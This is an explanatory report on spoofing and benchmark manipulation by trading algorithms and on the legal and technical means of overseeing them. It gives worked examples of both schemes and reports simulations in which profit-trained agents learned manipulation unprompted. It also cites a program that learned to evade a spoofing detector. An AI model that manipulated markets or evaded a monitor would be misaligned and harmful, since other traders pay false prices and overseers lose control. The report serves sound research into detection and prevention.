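# Human oversight of trading algorithms: feedback in training, live monitoring and testing as limits on market manipulation

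## Trading algorithms, manipulation and the three points at which people can intervene

A trading algorithm is a program that decides on and places orders in a market with little or no human involvement in each order. Banks, investment funds and market makers (traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices) run such programs. Many of these programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn by trial and error, with profit as the measure of success.

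Market manipulation is trading or placing orders to give other traders false signals or to produce an artificial price. Usually a person plans it, but a program that learns only from profit can start manipulating without anyone planning it, because misleading other traders is sometimes the most profitable strategy. People can try to prevent this during training, during live trading, and through tests before release and at intervals afterwards. Manipulation is easiest to see in individual orders.

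### The order book and a spoof in five steps

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, ordered by price. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. It waits in the book until someone takes the other side or the trader cancels it. A market order trades at once against the best offer waiting. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

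| Side | Price in dollars | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.06 | 400 |
| Sell | 100.05 | 300 |
| Sell | 100.04 | 300 |
| Buy | 100.02 | 300 |
| Buy | 100.01 | 400 |
| Buy | 100.00 | 300 |

The highest buying price, 100.02, is the best bid, and the lowest selling price, 100.04, is the best ask. Anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it back loses the two-cent difference. Each side of the book holds 1,000 shares. Other traders watch this balance because many waiting buy orders suggest that the price is about to rise.

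Spoofing exploits those readers. A spoofer places orders with the intent to cancel them before they fill, usually to feign demand or supply. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), the computer scientist David Byrd programmed a simulated trader to do this in five steps. The steps run as follows on the book above, with invented numbers.

1. The spoofer buys 200 shares at 100.04.
2. It places buy orders for 3,000 shares at 100.01, just under the best bid. The book now shows 4,000 shares wanted and 800 on offer.
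3. It waits. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their own bids, until the best bid stands at 100.08.
4. It cancels the 3,000-share order and enters it again at 100.07, close enough to the best bid to keep up the impression and far enough behind it that other people's orders fill first.
5. It sells its 200 shares at 100.08 and cancels the 3,000.

The spoofer has made four cents a share, or eight dollars. If it had sold right after step 1, it would have received 100.02 a share and lost four dollars. The buyers at 100.08 paid a price that depended on demand that has just disappeared. The scheme carries some risk, because a large enough sell order in step 2 would fill the 700 shares queued ahead of the spoofer's orders and leave it with unwanted stock.

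Each of these messages to the exchange is ordinary on its own, and the offence lies in their sequence. Traders cancel orders all day, especially market makers, who must reprice whenever the market moves. Byrd points out that the same few actions in a different order can rule out spoofing, since bids that arrive after a sale cannot have raised its price.

Spoofing is also common. Byrd cites a study of Korea Exchange data that found widespread spoofing aimed at moving prices, and counts 16 spoofing cases that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, filed and resolved in 2020. One settled for $920 million.

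### How a program learns from profit

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program learns which actions bring the highest total reward. Q-learning is probably its most common form. At each step the program needs only its current state and the actions available to it. For a trading program, the state might include whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders and how the price has moved. The actions might be to buy, sell, place a bid below the market, cancel or do nothing. After each action the program receives a number as its reward. Byrd's program received its gain or loss in dollars whenever it closed a position, minus a small cost for every request to the exchange.

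From experience the program estimates a value, Q, for each action *a* in each state *s*:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward, R, plus the average value of the states that may follow. V(s′) is the value of a following state, P is the probability of reaching it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If the program goes on to act as well as it can, V(s′) is the Q of the best action available in that state.

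The program does not know the probabilities in advance. It starts with arbitrary values, acts, sees what happens and corrects itself:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth (the reward *r* plus the best value now available) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but occasionally tries another, which is how it finds strategies that nobody gave it.

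Suppose a program has just bought the 200 shares in the example. Selling at once is worth −4 dollars. Placing the large bids costs ten cents in fees. In seven cases out of ten, the price then rises and the sale earns eight dollars; in the other three, the price doesn't move and the sale loses four. The average outcome is 4.40 dollars. With γ at 0.99, the value of placing the bids is −0.10 + 0.99 × 4.40, or about 4.26 dollars. The program can learn to place them without any concept of deception. It tries large bids a few times at random and reaches states where selling pays well, and repeated updates then raise the value of the action that led to those states.

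The figure of 4.26 does not show where the money came from. If the program had correctly predicted real demand and sold at 100.08, it would have earned the same eight dollars and received the same reward. A regulator's fine would matter if the program received it as a negative reward, but Byrd notes that penalties tend to come years later, after training is over.

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) had formalised this problem some years earlier in *Learning Unfair Trading*. Their model trader moves between levels of portfolio growth and can buy or sell two contracts, with or without a spoof, or do nothing. Apart from the target itself, only transaction costs count, so manipulation carries no penalty of its own. In a simulation on US index prices from early 1995, the manipulative strategy earned the most. But this result depends on the researchers' assumption that spoofing works.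 They represented a shortage of willing sellers as a blocked square on a grid and specified that a spoof would move the block out of the trader's way. The model therefore shows why a profit-seeker would spoof where spoofing works, but not how often it works. Byrd's simulation goes further because its other traders react to the order book by themselves, and a simple profit-maximising program in it also began spoofing unprompted.

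Penalizing bad outcomes is standard practice in reinforcement learning. To discourage reckless bets, for example, a developer can reduce the reward whenever returns swing too widely. Byrd argues that this works for harms a program can measure immediately, but not for market manipulation, which has no precise definition, arises from actions that are acceptable individually, and is unrelated to the task the program is learning. A penalty for manipulation would therefore need a definition from elsewhere, and the law is the obvious place to look for one.

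### Intent in US law, effect in EU law

The US Commodity Exchange Act, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Under the CFTC's guidance, which Byrd quotes, reckless trading is not a spoofing violation. The statute covers futures and other derivatives. For shares, US authorities rely on the more general bans on manipulation in securities law.

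Suppose a firm trained a program on profit alone and it learned the five steps above. Under the American definition, an investigator has to find a person who meant to cancel the 3,000-share order. If the strategy was written by hand, the code is evidence of intent, because somebody wrote the line that withdraws the bids after the sale. A learned strategy is stored as numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and the engineers can truthfully say that they trained the program to make a profit. Byrd says that a human trader can hardly spoof by accident but a program's owner plausibly can, and cautiously concludes that inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation.

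This reading of that one clause seems right, but it protects firms less than it appears to. A separate CFTC rule against manipulative and deceptive devices, Rule 180.1, covers reckless conduct. A firm that has seen the pattern in its own logs and leaves the program running will also struggle to argue that the next spoof was inadvertent.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effect on the market. It covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures an abnormal or artificial price. It expressly includes cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but the lack of a plan is not in itself a defence. For the firm whose algorithm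 taught itself to spoof, the authority has largely made its case once it shows that the 3,000-share bid misled other traders. A companion directive requires member states to have criminal penalties for manipulation, but this requirement covers only deliberate conduct.

The European approach is also difficult to apply, because the large bid was a real offer while it stood, and anyone with enough shares to sell could have traded against it. To call the signal false, an authority must either claim that the trader did not want those shares, which is again a claim about purpose, or point to a pattern that honest traders rarely produce. An annex to the regulation lists indicators of such patterns, including orders that change the best displayed prices and disappear before execution. A definition based on patterns is more useful for learning programs, because a person or a model can recognise a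 pattern in a record of orders, which does not include the trader's intention.

It is unclear even among human traders what counts as manipulation. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues compare spoofing with "pinging", in which a fast trader places orders between the best bid and the best ask and cancels them almost instantly, to find out whether large hidden orders are waiting there. They describe the trader as never intending these orders to fill, yet they treat spoofing as plainly illegal and pinging as only controversial.

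UK regulators hold firms responsible for the AI systems they use. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026 on AI agents that act for consumers, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), they said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, also places the duty to comply on the firm and its senior managers, whether they built the system or bought it. Neither statement is about manipulation, but both make it hard for a firm to blame its software.

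### Where people can intervene

During training, people can give the program feedback on how it trades, in addition to the profit signal. They can rate stretches of trading or pick the more acceptable of two, and a second model can learn to predict these judgments so that nobody has to watch every order. They can label past sequences of orders as spoofing or honest and use them to train a spoofing detector, a model that scores a sequence from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles spoofing. They can also write rules and have a model judge the program's conduct against them.

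The signal can then alter the reward, so that the program learns to value suspicious profits less, or alter the choice of action, so that the program is less likely to take a step that would complete a suspicious sequence. Either way, the program learns to avoid the behaviour that the signal flags, which may not be the same as manipulation. Byrd mentions an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing program learned to escape a detector by making its orders look like market making.

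Once the program is trading, people or automated alerts can watch its orders, and a kill switch can cancel any that are open and stop the program. Public market data are anonymous, so outsiders who rely on them cannot tell that the bids in step 2 and the sale in step 5 came from the same trader. The firm can, and so can an exchange or regulator with access to traders' identities. Timing is a harder problem, because the pattern is complete only when the spoofer has sold and cancelled, and by then the buyers at 100.08 have paid. An alert that waits for the whole pattern will therefore come too late to stop the first spoof, though it will stop a second. An alert that fires at step 2 will also stop many honest traders.

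Validation is a formal check, before release or at set intervals, that the algorithm and its controls work as intended and comply with the rules. EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to carry out such checks. The results depend on the test market. If the tester replays recorded prices, no one reacts to the program's orders, so spoofing can't move prices or make a profit, and a program that would spoof in a live market may look harmless. A simulation can reveal the behaviour if its traders respond to orders much as real ones do. If a program keeps learning after release, it soon differs from the version that passed the test, which is one reason to repeat the test.

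Some firms expect the emphasis to shift between these points. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on discussions the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that validation, which traditionally means trying to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in that form as AI agents spread. Participants also saw agents as a challenge to the idea of a "human in the loop", and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

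### How far finance uses learning systems now

The best recent evidence for the UK is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 answered the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on AI agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

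The survey grouped trading with starting payments and signing off decisions about customers, so these figures don't show trading separately. No more than 9% of the 105 respondents, or about nine firms, had agents doing such sensitive work or planned to within a year. The trade journalist Zak Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also reports that AI has only a limited role in autonomous trading and execution. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

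The participating firms reported these numbers themselves, and the numbers cover only AI agents. A firm can run hundreds of ordinary trading algorithms, which place orders without a person approving each one, and still report no autonomous agents. The numbers also don't show how many trading algorithms learn from reward, which is the figure that matters most for self-taught manipulation.

The survey's findings on oversight are less reassuring. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half periodic reviews. Legal 500's summary links this to data risks, where controls before deployment were more common than checks afterwards. It also notes that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms for the most important systems from outside suppliers. A firm that relies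 on these would find it hard to test for manipulation itself.

Hong Kong's securities regulator found somewhat more use of AI agents close to the market. Its survey of July and August 2026 covered 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of respondents already used AI agents, including for some trading-related work, and another 25% were trying them out. The regulator wants firms to set clear objectives, limit what an agent may access and do, and keep the means to monitor it and step in. It expects stronger controls for agents with more powers, but does not ask that a person approve every action.

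## An agent that learned to move a benchmark price for profit

A spoofer leaves cancelled orders behind, but a trader can also manipulate a price with orders that all fill, if a larger sum depends on that price. Benchmarks, which are published estimates of market value used in other contracts, are particularly vulnerable to this. For example, a contract may require a buyer to pay the closing price on a given day for a large block of shares. The seller gains if that price is high, and may be able to raise it by buying some shares that afternoon.

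The best-known benchmark manipulation scandal concerned LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an estimate of what banks paid to borrow from each other. Loans worth more than $300 trillion depended on it, and the banks that supplied the figures had a stake in the result. Regulators then pressed for benchmarks based on actual trades. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulated a trader who manipulates a trade-based benchmark with a hand-written strategy. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies found through reinforcement learning. The legal scholar Michael Barr joined the group for a 2021 draft on the legal implications, *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law*.

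### The simulated market

The 2019 market has one security, a limit order book, ten background traders and one manipulator. A run lasts 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrives at random, about 50 times in a run. On each arrival, the trader withdraws any order still waiting and places a new one for a single unit. Nobody can own or owe more than ten units.

The security has an underlying value that fluctuates around 100,000 and tends to return there, and each trader has only a rough estimate of it. A background trader adjusts its estimate for its own reasons to hold the security, then sets a price that includes a random profit of up to 1,000. If an order already in the book offers enough of that profit, the trader accepts that order. Economists call such traders "zero-intelligence" because they follow a simple pricing rule and do not plan ahead.

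At the end of the run, the researchers calculate the benchmark, β, as the volume-weighted average price, which is the total money paid divided by the number of units traded. Every trade here is for one unit, so this is the plain average of all trade prices. They chose this formula because Duffie and Dworczak (2014) had found it fairly resistant to manipulation in their theoretical paper *Robust Benchmark Design*.

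The background traders have no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator also holds a contract tied to it, and its final payoff is

$$V = V_{\text{market}} + \psi\,\beta$$

Here V_market is what the manipulator makes from trading, and ψ is the size of the contract, either +40 or −40 units. At +40, each point on the benchmark is worth 40 points to the manipulator. The contract is four times the largest position the manipulator can hold in the market.

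The hand-written strategy shifts every order price by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the contract's payoff. With ψ at +40, the manipulator bids more than it thinks the security is worth and asks more when it sells. It could choose a shift of 0, which is honest trading, or a shift of 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The researchers simulated each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would do better by switching alone. They varied how much the security's value moved and how clearly traders could see it. In every setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500, or 2.5% of the security's average value. A shift of 5,000 probably lost more in bad trades than it added to the contract's payoff.

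### Two ways of learning the strategy

In the learning experiments, the program had to find its own way of trading. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, says that the researchers rewarded the program for profit and gave it no other objective. They trained agents separately with two methods.

One was a deep Q-network. It works like the Q-learning described earlier, except that a neural network estimates the value of each action, because a table cannot list every combination of prices and holdings. The program still chooses from a fixed set of actions.

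The other was deep deterministic policy gradient, which lets the program choose any number within a range, such as an exact price. It uses two networks. The actor, μ, proposes an action *a* in state *s*, and the critic estimates its value, Q. Training then changes the actor's parameters, θ, in whichever direction the critic estimates will raise the value:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

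The last factor measures how the estimated value changes when the action changes slightly, and the factor before it measures how the action changes with the parameters. If a slightly higher bid seems to bring more total profit, the actor learns to bid slightly higher.

With both methods, the programs traded heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark far enough that they gained more on the contract than they lost on the trades. Rauterberg treats the results as two separate demonstrations that an algorithm can learn to do this by itself.

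He also writes, correctly, that the programs had no direct instructions to manipulate. But their payoff included the contract, so moving the benchmark was one of two ways to earn more. The researchers left the programs to learn how to move it and whether doing so was worth the cost. This design makes the result less surprising than it may sound, and it matters for the legal question of what an owner should have foreseen.

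### Who gains and who pays

In the 2019 simulations, the manipulator's trading profit fell but its total profit rose. The background traders also did better, because the manipulator was now trading with them at prices that favoured them. They had no reason to avoid it and, Rauterberg adds, no reason to report it. Shearer and Rauterberg describe the same pattern of gains and losses for both the hand-written and the learned strategies.

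They also found that the combined surplus of everyone trading rose, but only because the total included the manipulator's gain on the contract. It left out the person on the other side of the contract, who is not in the simulation and loses the same amount. Excluding the contract, the combined surplus fell, because the manipulator's overpayments drew other traders into positions they would not otherwise have wanted.

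A small invented example shows how the sums work. A program's owner has a contract that pays one dollar per share on 50,000 shares for every dollar by which the benchmark exceeds $20.00, the true value of the stock. During the hour that sets the benchmark, other people trade 8,000 shares among themselves at $20.00. The program buys 2,000 shares at an average of $20.30. The benchmark is then

$$\frac{8{,}000 \times 20.00 + 2{,}000 \times 20.30}{10{,}000} = 20.06$$

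The contract pays 50,000 × $0.06, or $3,000. The next day the program sells its 2,000 shares at $20.00 and loses $600.

| Party | Result on trades | Result on contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's owner | −$600 | +$3,000 | +$2,400 |
| Traders who sold to the program | +$600 | $0 | +$600 |
| Other side of the contract | $0 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |

More generally, suppose the program buys *m* shares at *d* dollars above their true value, out of *N* shares traded in total, and the contract covers *H* shares. The program loses *md* on the trades. The benchmark rises by *md/N*, so the contract gains *Hmd/N*. The scheme makes money whenever *H* is greater than *N*, meaning the contract covers more shares than are traded while the benchmark is set. In the example, *H* is five times *N*, so each dollar lost on the trades gains five on the contract. Real contracts tied to a benchmark often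 cover far more than is traded to set it.

A reviewer who sees only the program's trades will find that it bought 2,000 shares at poor prices and sold them the next day for $600 less. It cancelled no orders, and anyone looking for suspicious profits would pass over a loss. The trades look clumsy, perhaps made for a client in a hurry. The reviewer would have to see the contract to recognize the motive, and the contract may be held by another desk or traded in a different market.

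A firm that owns the contract might still have an honest reason to buy during the benchmark hour. It might earlier have sold borrowed shares to protect itself against a fall in the price, and now be buying shares to close that position. A reviewer has to see all of the firm's positions to know whether the purchases reduced its risk or only raised the price.

### From ten traders to a real market

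The simulated traders do not notice that somebody is pushing the price, so they do not try to profit from it, as professional traders would. If professionals sold heavily into the program's bids, *N* would grow and the benchmark would move less for the same loss. Rauterberg notes that some of the simulations included a market maker, but none of the background traders learned. The 2019 paper also acknowledges that it tested only one simple benchmark and one type of manipulator, which was not necessarily the most effective; a better one would strengthen the result.

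Learning is also harder in a live market because it produces only one closing price a day, which news also moves, while a simulator can repeat the same trading day tens of thousands of times. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) addresses this problem in a model where a trader can profit from moving the price without any outside contract. Trades shift the price permanently, but not in proportion to their size. For example, buying in small pieces might raise the price more than selling everything at once lowers it.

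The researchers gave two methods the same limited data. One estimated how strongly trades move the price and calculated a strategy from that estimate. The other, deep deterministic policy gradient, is a learning algorithm and was given no market model. At intermediate volatility, the learning algorithm found profitable manipulation even with fairly little data, and it did better than the calculated strategy when estimation errors affected that strategy. At low volatility, the calculated strategy was better. At high volatility, neither method found any manipulation, presumably because random price changes hid the effect of its own trades. A shortage of data therefore offers some protection, but mainly in highly volatile markets.

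Other simulations have had mixed results. The dissertation *Decoding the Game* (2024) describes Q-learning traders with private information who learned to buy so that uninformed traders would follow them. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) found that AI traders fell short of the best possible strategy when many were learning at once. They urge caution about extrapolating from studies with a single learner, and the benchmark experiment had only one.

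Rauterberg calls the problem "serious and imminent". The experiments are better evidence that it is serious than that it is imminent. They show that a profit-seeking program can find this strategy in a market with a realistic order book, but not how often such a program would succeed against competent opponents. Evidence from real firms is scarce. In his Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking (2023), Wellman said he was confident that trading firms use advanced AI widely, but that their secrecy makes the extent impossible to measure.

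### Whose intent?

Rauterberg explains that manipulation under US securities law generally requires both intent and a manipulative act. A person who deliberately traded like the simulated agents would plausibly have committed manipulation. But with these agents, as with a learned spoof, intent is hard to prove because the owner asked only for profit. The manipulative act is also hard to prove because each trade, on its own, was a real purchase or sale. Wellman calls this an "AI loophole" because the law assumes that people make the decisions.

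The legal scholars Gregory Scopino (2015) and Yesha Yadav (2016) had raised the concern before the experiment. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl raised it in 2021 and stressed the "black box", the difficulty of seeing why a learned program acts as it does. Rauterberg presents the simulations as evidence that their worry is practical. Yadav doubts that the obvious solutions, negligence or strict liability, would work well for trading algorithms either.

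The closest recent American rulings concern human traders. The hedge fund manager Neil Phillips bought an option on the exchange rate between the dollar and the South African rand. It cost $2 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and would pay $20 million if the rate reached a set level. A jury found that he had traded in the currency market to push the rate there. In 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction in *United States v. Phillips*. *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Phillips had argued that the statute he was convicted under did not cover his currency trades. According to Morvillo Abramowitz's *Reaching Across Borders* (2025), the appeals court held that it was enough that the option was a swap, which the statute does cover. Trading in one market to profit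 in another therefore does not automatically protect a trader.

Prosecutors do not always win such cases, even against people. The crypto trader Avraham Eisenberg moved the price of a token to raise the value of linked positions, then borrowed over $100 million against them. He publicly called this a "highly profitable trading strategy". A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 the judge set the verdict aside, partly because of where the commodities charges were brought (WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, 2025). The decision did not declare the strategy lawful. *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025) explains that when someone manipulates a price purely by trading, prosecutors struggle to show that the price did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.

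Regulators who want to apply existing fraud laws to a learning program must also find a person who meant to manipulate the market, which Ropes & Gray (2026) identifies as a key challenge. Joe Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, says in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In September 2026, Hall (2026) wrote that when he made this argument earlier that summer, he had assumed that a machine devising its own manipulative strategy was hypothetical.

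The loophole is probably narrower for an owner who sets up a program as the researchers did. Anyone who includes a benchmark contract in the reward, and lets the program trade in the market that sets the benchmark, has created an incentive to manipulate. Now that the experiment has been published, a court might well regard that as reckless, which is enough under some US rules. Blame is harder to assign when one desk runs the program, another holds the contract, and managers keep whichever version earns the firm most. Their selection then rewards manipulation even though no one has explicitly tied the program's reward to the contract. EU law focuses on effects, so it depends less on finding someone to blame, and it expressly covers manipulating the calculation of a benchmark.

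### What a careful owner could do

In December 2023, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which drew partly on this research. The bill would have removed the need to prove intent when someone deploys an AI system that breaks securities law, unless that person "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Rauterberg reads the bill's test as a negligence standard in practice. He favours a broader shift in the same direction, with more rules that apply before harm occurs and milder penalties that don't require proof of malice.

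A negligence standard would still need to define what a careful firm does. The experiment suggests one precaution, which is to leave benchmark contracts out of the program's reward. This sets ψ to zero in the payoff formula, so the program gains nothing by overpaying to move the price. The precaution works only if managers also ignore the contracts when they choose between versions of the program.

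The firm can also test the program with the contract reversed, as the researchers did by running the market at +40 and −40. If the program buys at a loss in one case and sells at a loss in the other, and the firm has no earlier hedge to close, the program is probably trading to move the benchmark. As with spoofing, a test on recorded prices would miss this.

Benchmark administrators could make the strategy more expensive, for instance by using more trades (a larger *N*). Shearer and colleagues doubt that administrators will do enough on their own. Many benchmarks are by-products that earn their publishers little, and users find it hard to leave an established benchmark even when a better design exists. International principles and EU rules already require sound methods, but the researchers noted that, as of 2019, regulators had not prescribed benchmark design at the level of individual trades.

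## Training an agent with a spoofing detector

A firm can leave a benchmark contract out of a program's reward, but it can't leave out trading profit, which is the incentive to spoof. The program therefore needs a second signal that separates money made by spoofing from money made honestly. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd built a spoofing detector to provide this signal and trained trading agents with it. He believed his method was the first to discourage accidental spoofing during training, and his experiment is still the most direct test of the idea.

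He first wrote a spoofer by hand and trained the detector to recognise it. He then confirmed that an agent rewarded only for profit would start spoofing by itself. He let the detector influence an agent's training only after these two steps.

### The simulated market and its spoofer

Byrd used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator that he helped build. He filled it with 500 zero-intelligence traders, who bid and offer at random around a private valuation, and 500 value traders, who buy when the price is below their own estimate and sell when it is above. The last ten were order-book traders, the ones a spoof works by misleading. They are fast programs that predict the next price movement from the balance of waiting orders.

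The other traders' messages took between 21 and 399 microseconds to reach the exchange. The experimental agent's messages took 33 nanoseconds, as if its computer stood next to the exchange's. This probably made spoofing less risky for the agent than for a slower trader, since it could withdraw its bids before anyone else reacted.

The hand-written spoofer followed the five steps described earlier. Byrd ran it for 960 simulated trading days, varying the size of the fake orders and their distance from the best price, and for another 200 days in an "honest" mode that left out the manipulative steps. Larger fake orders hurt the order-book traders more, up to a limit, but distance made no difference within the range he tried. The thousand other traders gained a little. Byrd presumes that the order-book traders normally exploit them and that the spoofer disrupted this.

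### Learning to recognise a spoof

The simulator records who sent each order, so Byrd could reconstruct what every trader did each day and cut the record into separate sequences of 20 actions. He labelled a sequence as spoofing if it came from the hand-written spoofer outside its honest mode, and as honest otherwise. Of the 2,611,707 sequences, 84,666 (about 3.2%) were labelled as spoofing.

The human input was this rule and the spoofer's code. Byrd decided what spoofing looks like when he wrote the five steps. The software then generated and labeled the sequences, trained the detector and later passed the detector's scores to the learning agents. No person judged the sequences one by one, as people do when they rate an agent's trading.

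The detector is a neural network that takes 20 actions and returns a score, D, from 0 to 1. Byrd tested four inputs for each action: whether the trader placed or cancelled an order, whether it was to buy or sell, how its price compared with the best price, and its quantity. The first two alone were enough for the network he chose, which raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoof in about 522,000 sequences kept out of its training. Quantity alone identified about 8% of the spoofs, and price alone was useless.

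This result is surprising because the size of the fake order is what moves the price. It means the detector recognises the rhythm of placing and cancelling orders, whatever their size. That rhythm may stand out more in this simulation than in a real market. Byrd lists no market makers among his traders, and market makers place and cancel orders on both sides all day. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how many market makers the detector would wrongly flag.

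### Two ways to use the score

Byrd's learning agent used Q-learning. It held either a fixed quantity of shares or none, and it chose its actions based on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it had bids waiting and whether selling would meet its profit target. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel its bids, move them to follow the price, or do nothing. None of these actions is a spoof by itself, so the agent had to combine them to produce one. This left no spoofing action for a designer to delete, whereas the model that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues built had a separate action for manipulative purchases.

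His first form of feedback is reward shaping, which changes the reward before the agent learns from it. When the agent closes a position at a profit of *r*, the program computes

$$r' = r\,(1 - D)$$

where D is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. Losses count in full. A successful spoof can never count for less than zero, however certain the detector is, so the method withholds a reward and does not impose a fine. Ng and colleagues, who formalised reward shaping in 1999, wanted to speed up learning without changing which strategy is best. Byrd uses it to change which strategy is best.

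The second form, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's choice. Byrd took it from research on text-based games, in which a model that had learned norms from stories steered the player's actions. The agent normally picks an action *a* in state *s* with the probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

so that actions with higher estimated values, Q, are more likely but others still get a try. The sum runs over all available actions, *b*. Byrd scaled the rewards down first, because an earlier version trained on raw dollar amounts lost money, perhaps after a few large early gains had distorted its choices.

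With reranking, the program adds each possible action to the agent's last 19 and lets the detector score the result. It then uses that score, D_a, to shrink the action's value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,(1-D_a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)\,(1-D_b)}}$$

Suppose the agent holds shares, has large bids waiting and has just seen the price rise. Selling has an estimated value of 4, while cancelling the bids and doing nothing each have a value of 1. Without the detector, the probability of selling is 91%. If the detector scores the sequence at 0.9 when it ends in a sale and at 0.1 when it ends in either of the other actions, that probability falls to 23%.

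The formula has two weaknesses. Even a score of 1 doesn't rule an action out, because the action still gets a weight of *e*⁰, or 1, the same as a harmless action with no expected profit. And if an action's estimated value is negative, a high score brings the exponent closer to zero and makes the action more likely. Profitable spoofs have positive values, so the second weakness may have mattered little here, but a developer who copied the formula would want to fix it.

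Shaping also makes the penalty part of the values that the agent learns, whereas under reranking those values still reflect the full profit from spoofing. An agent trained with reranking would therefore probably start spoofing again if its owner switched the detector off after training.

### Profits and scores

Byrd compared the guided agents with two fixed policies and two other learners. The restricted learner could only buy at once, sell or do nothing. The unconstrained learner had all six actions and no detector. The learners trained for ten simulated days and then traded for another ten, and Byrd repeated this ten times for each version.

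| Agent | Mean detector score | Agent's mean profit, $ | Mean result per order-book trader, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learner with shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

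The dollar figures appear to be daily averages per trader, and the last column appears to exclude the fastest order-book trader, which has its own column in Byrd's table. If so, the gains and losses of all 1,011 traders sum to within $1,000 of zero in every row, as they should when one trader's gain is another's loss.

The restricted learner shows that an agent can learn to make money here without spoofing. It lost money on only 5% of days, and its average loss on those days was only $195. The unconstrained learner spoofed, and its profit depended heavily on the size of its bids: $23,644 at 750 shares, $120,997 at 1,500, and the $61,764 in the table at 2,500. The detector was trained only on the hand-written spoofer, yet it gave the unconstrained learner's strategy a mean score of 0.755, so what it had learned was not specific to one program.

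As a student under Byrd's supervision, Warlick (2024) repeated this part of the work in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, using a deep Q-network instead of the table of values. This agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often found profitable strategies that did not involve spoofing. Warlick suggests that the network was better than the table at inferring hidden patterns in the market, such as the behaviour of the market maker. Training on profit in this simulator is therefore likely, but not certain, to produce spoofing.

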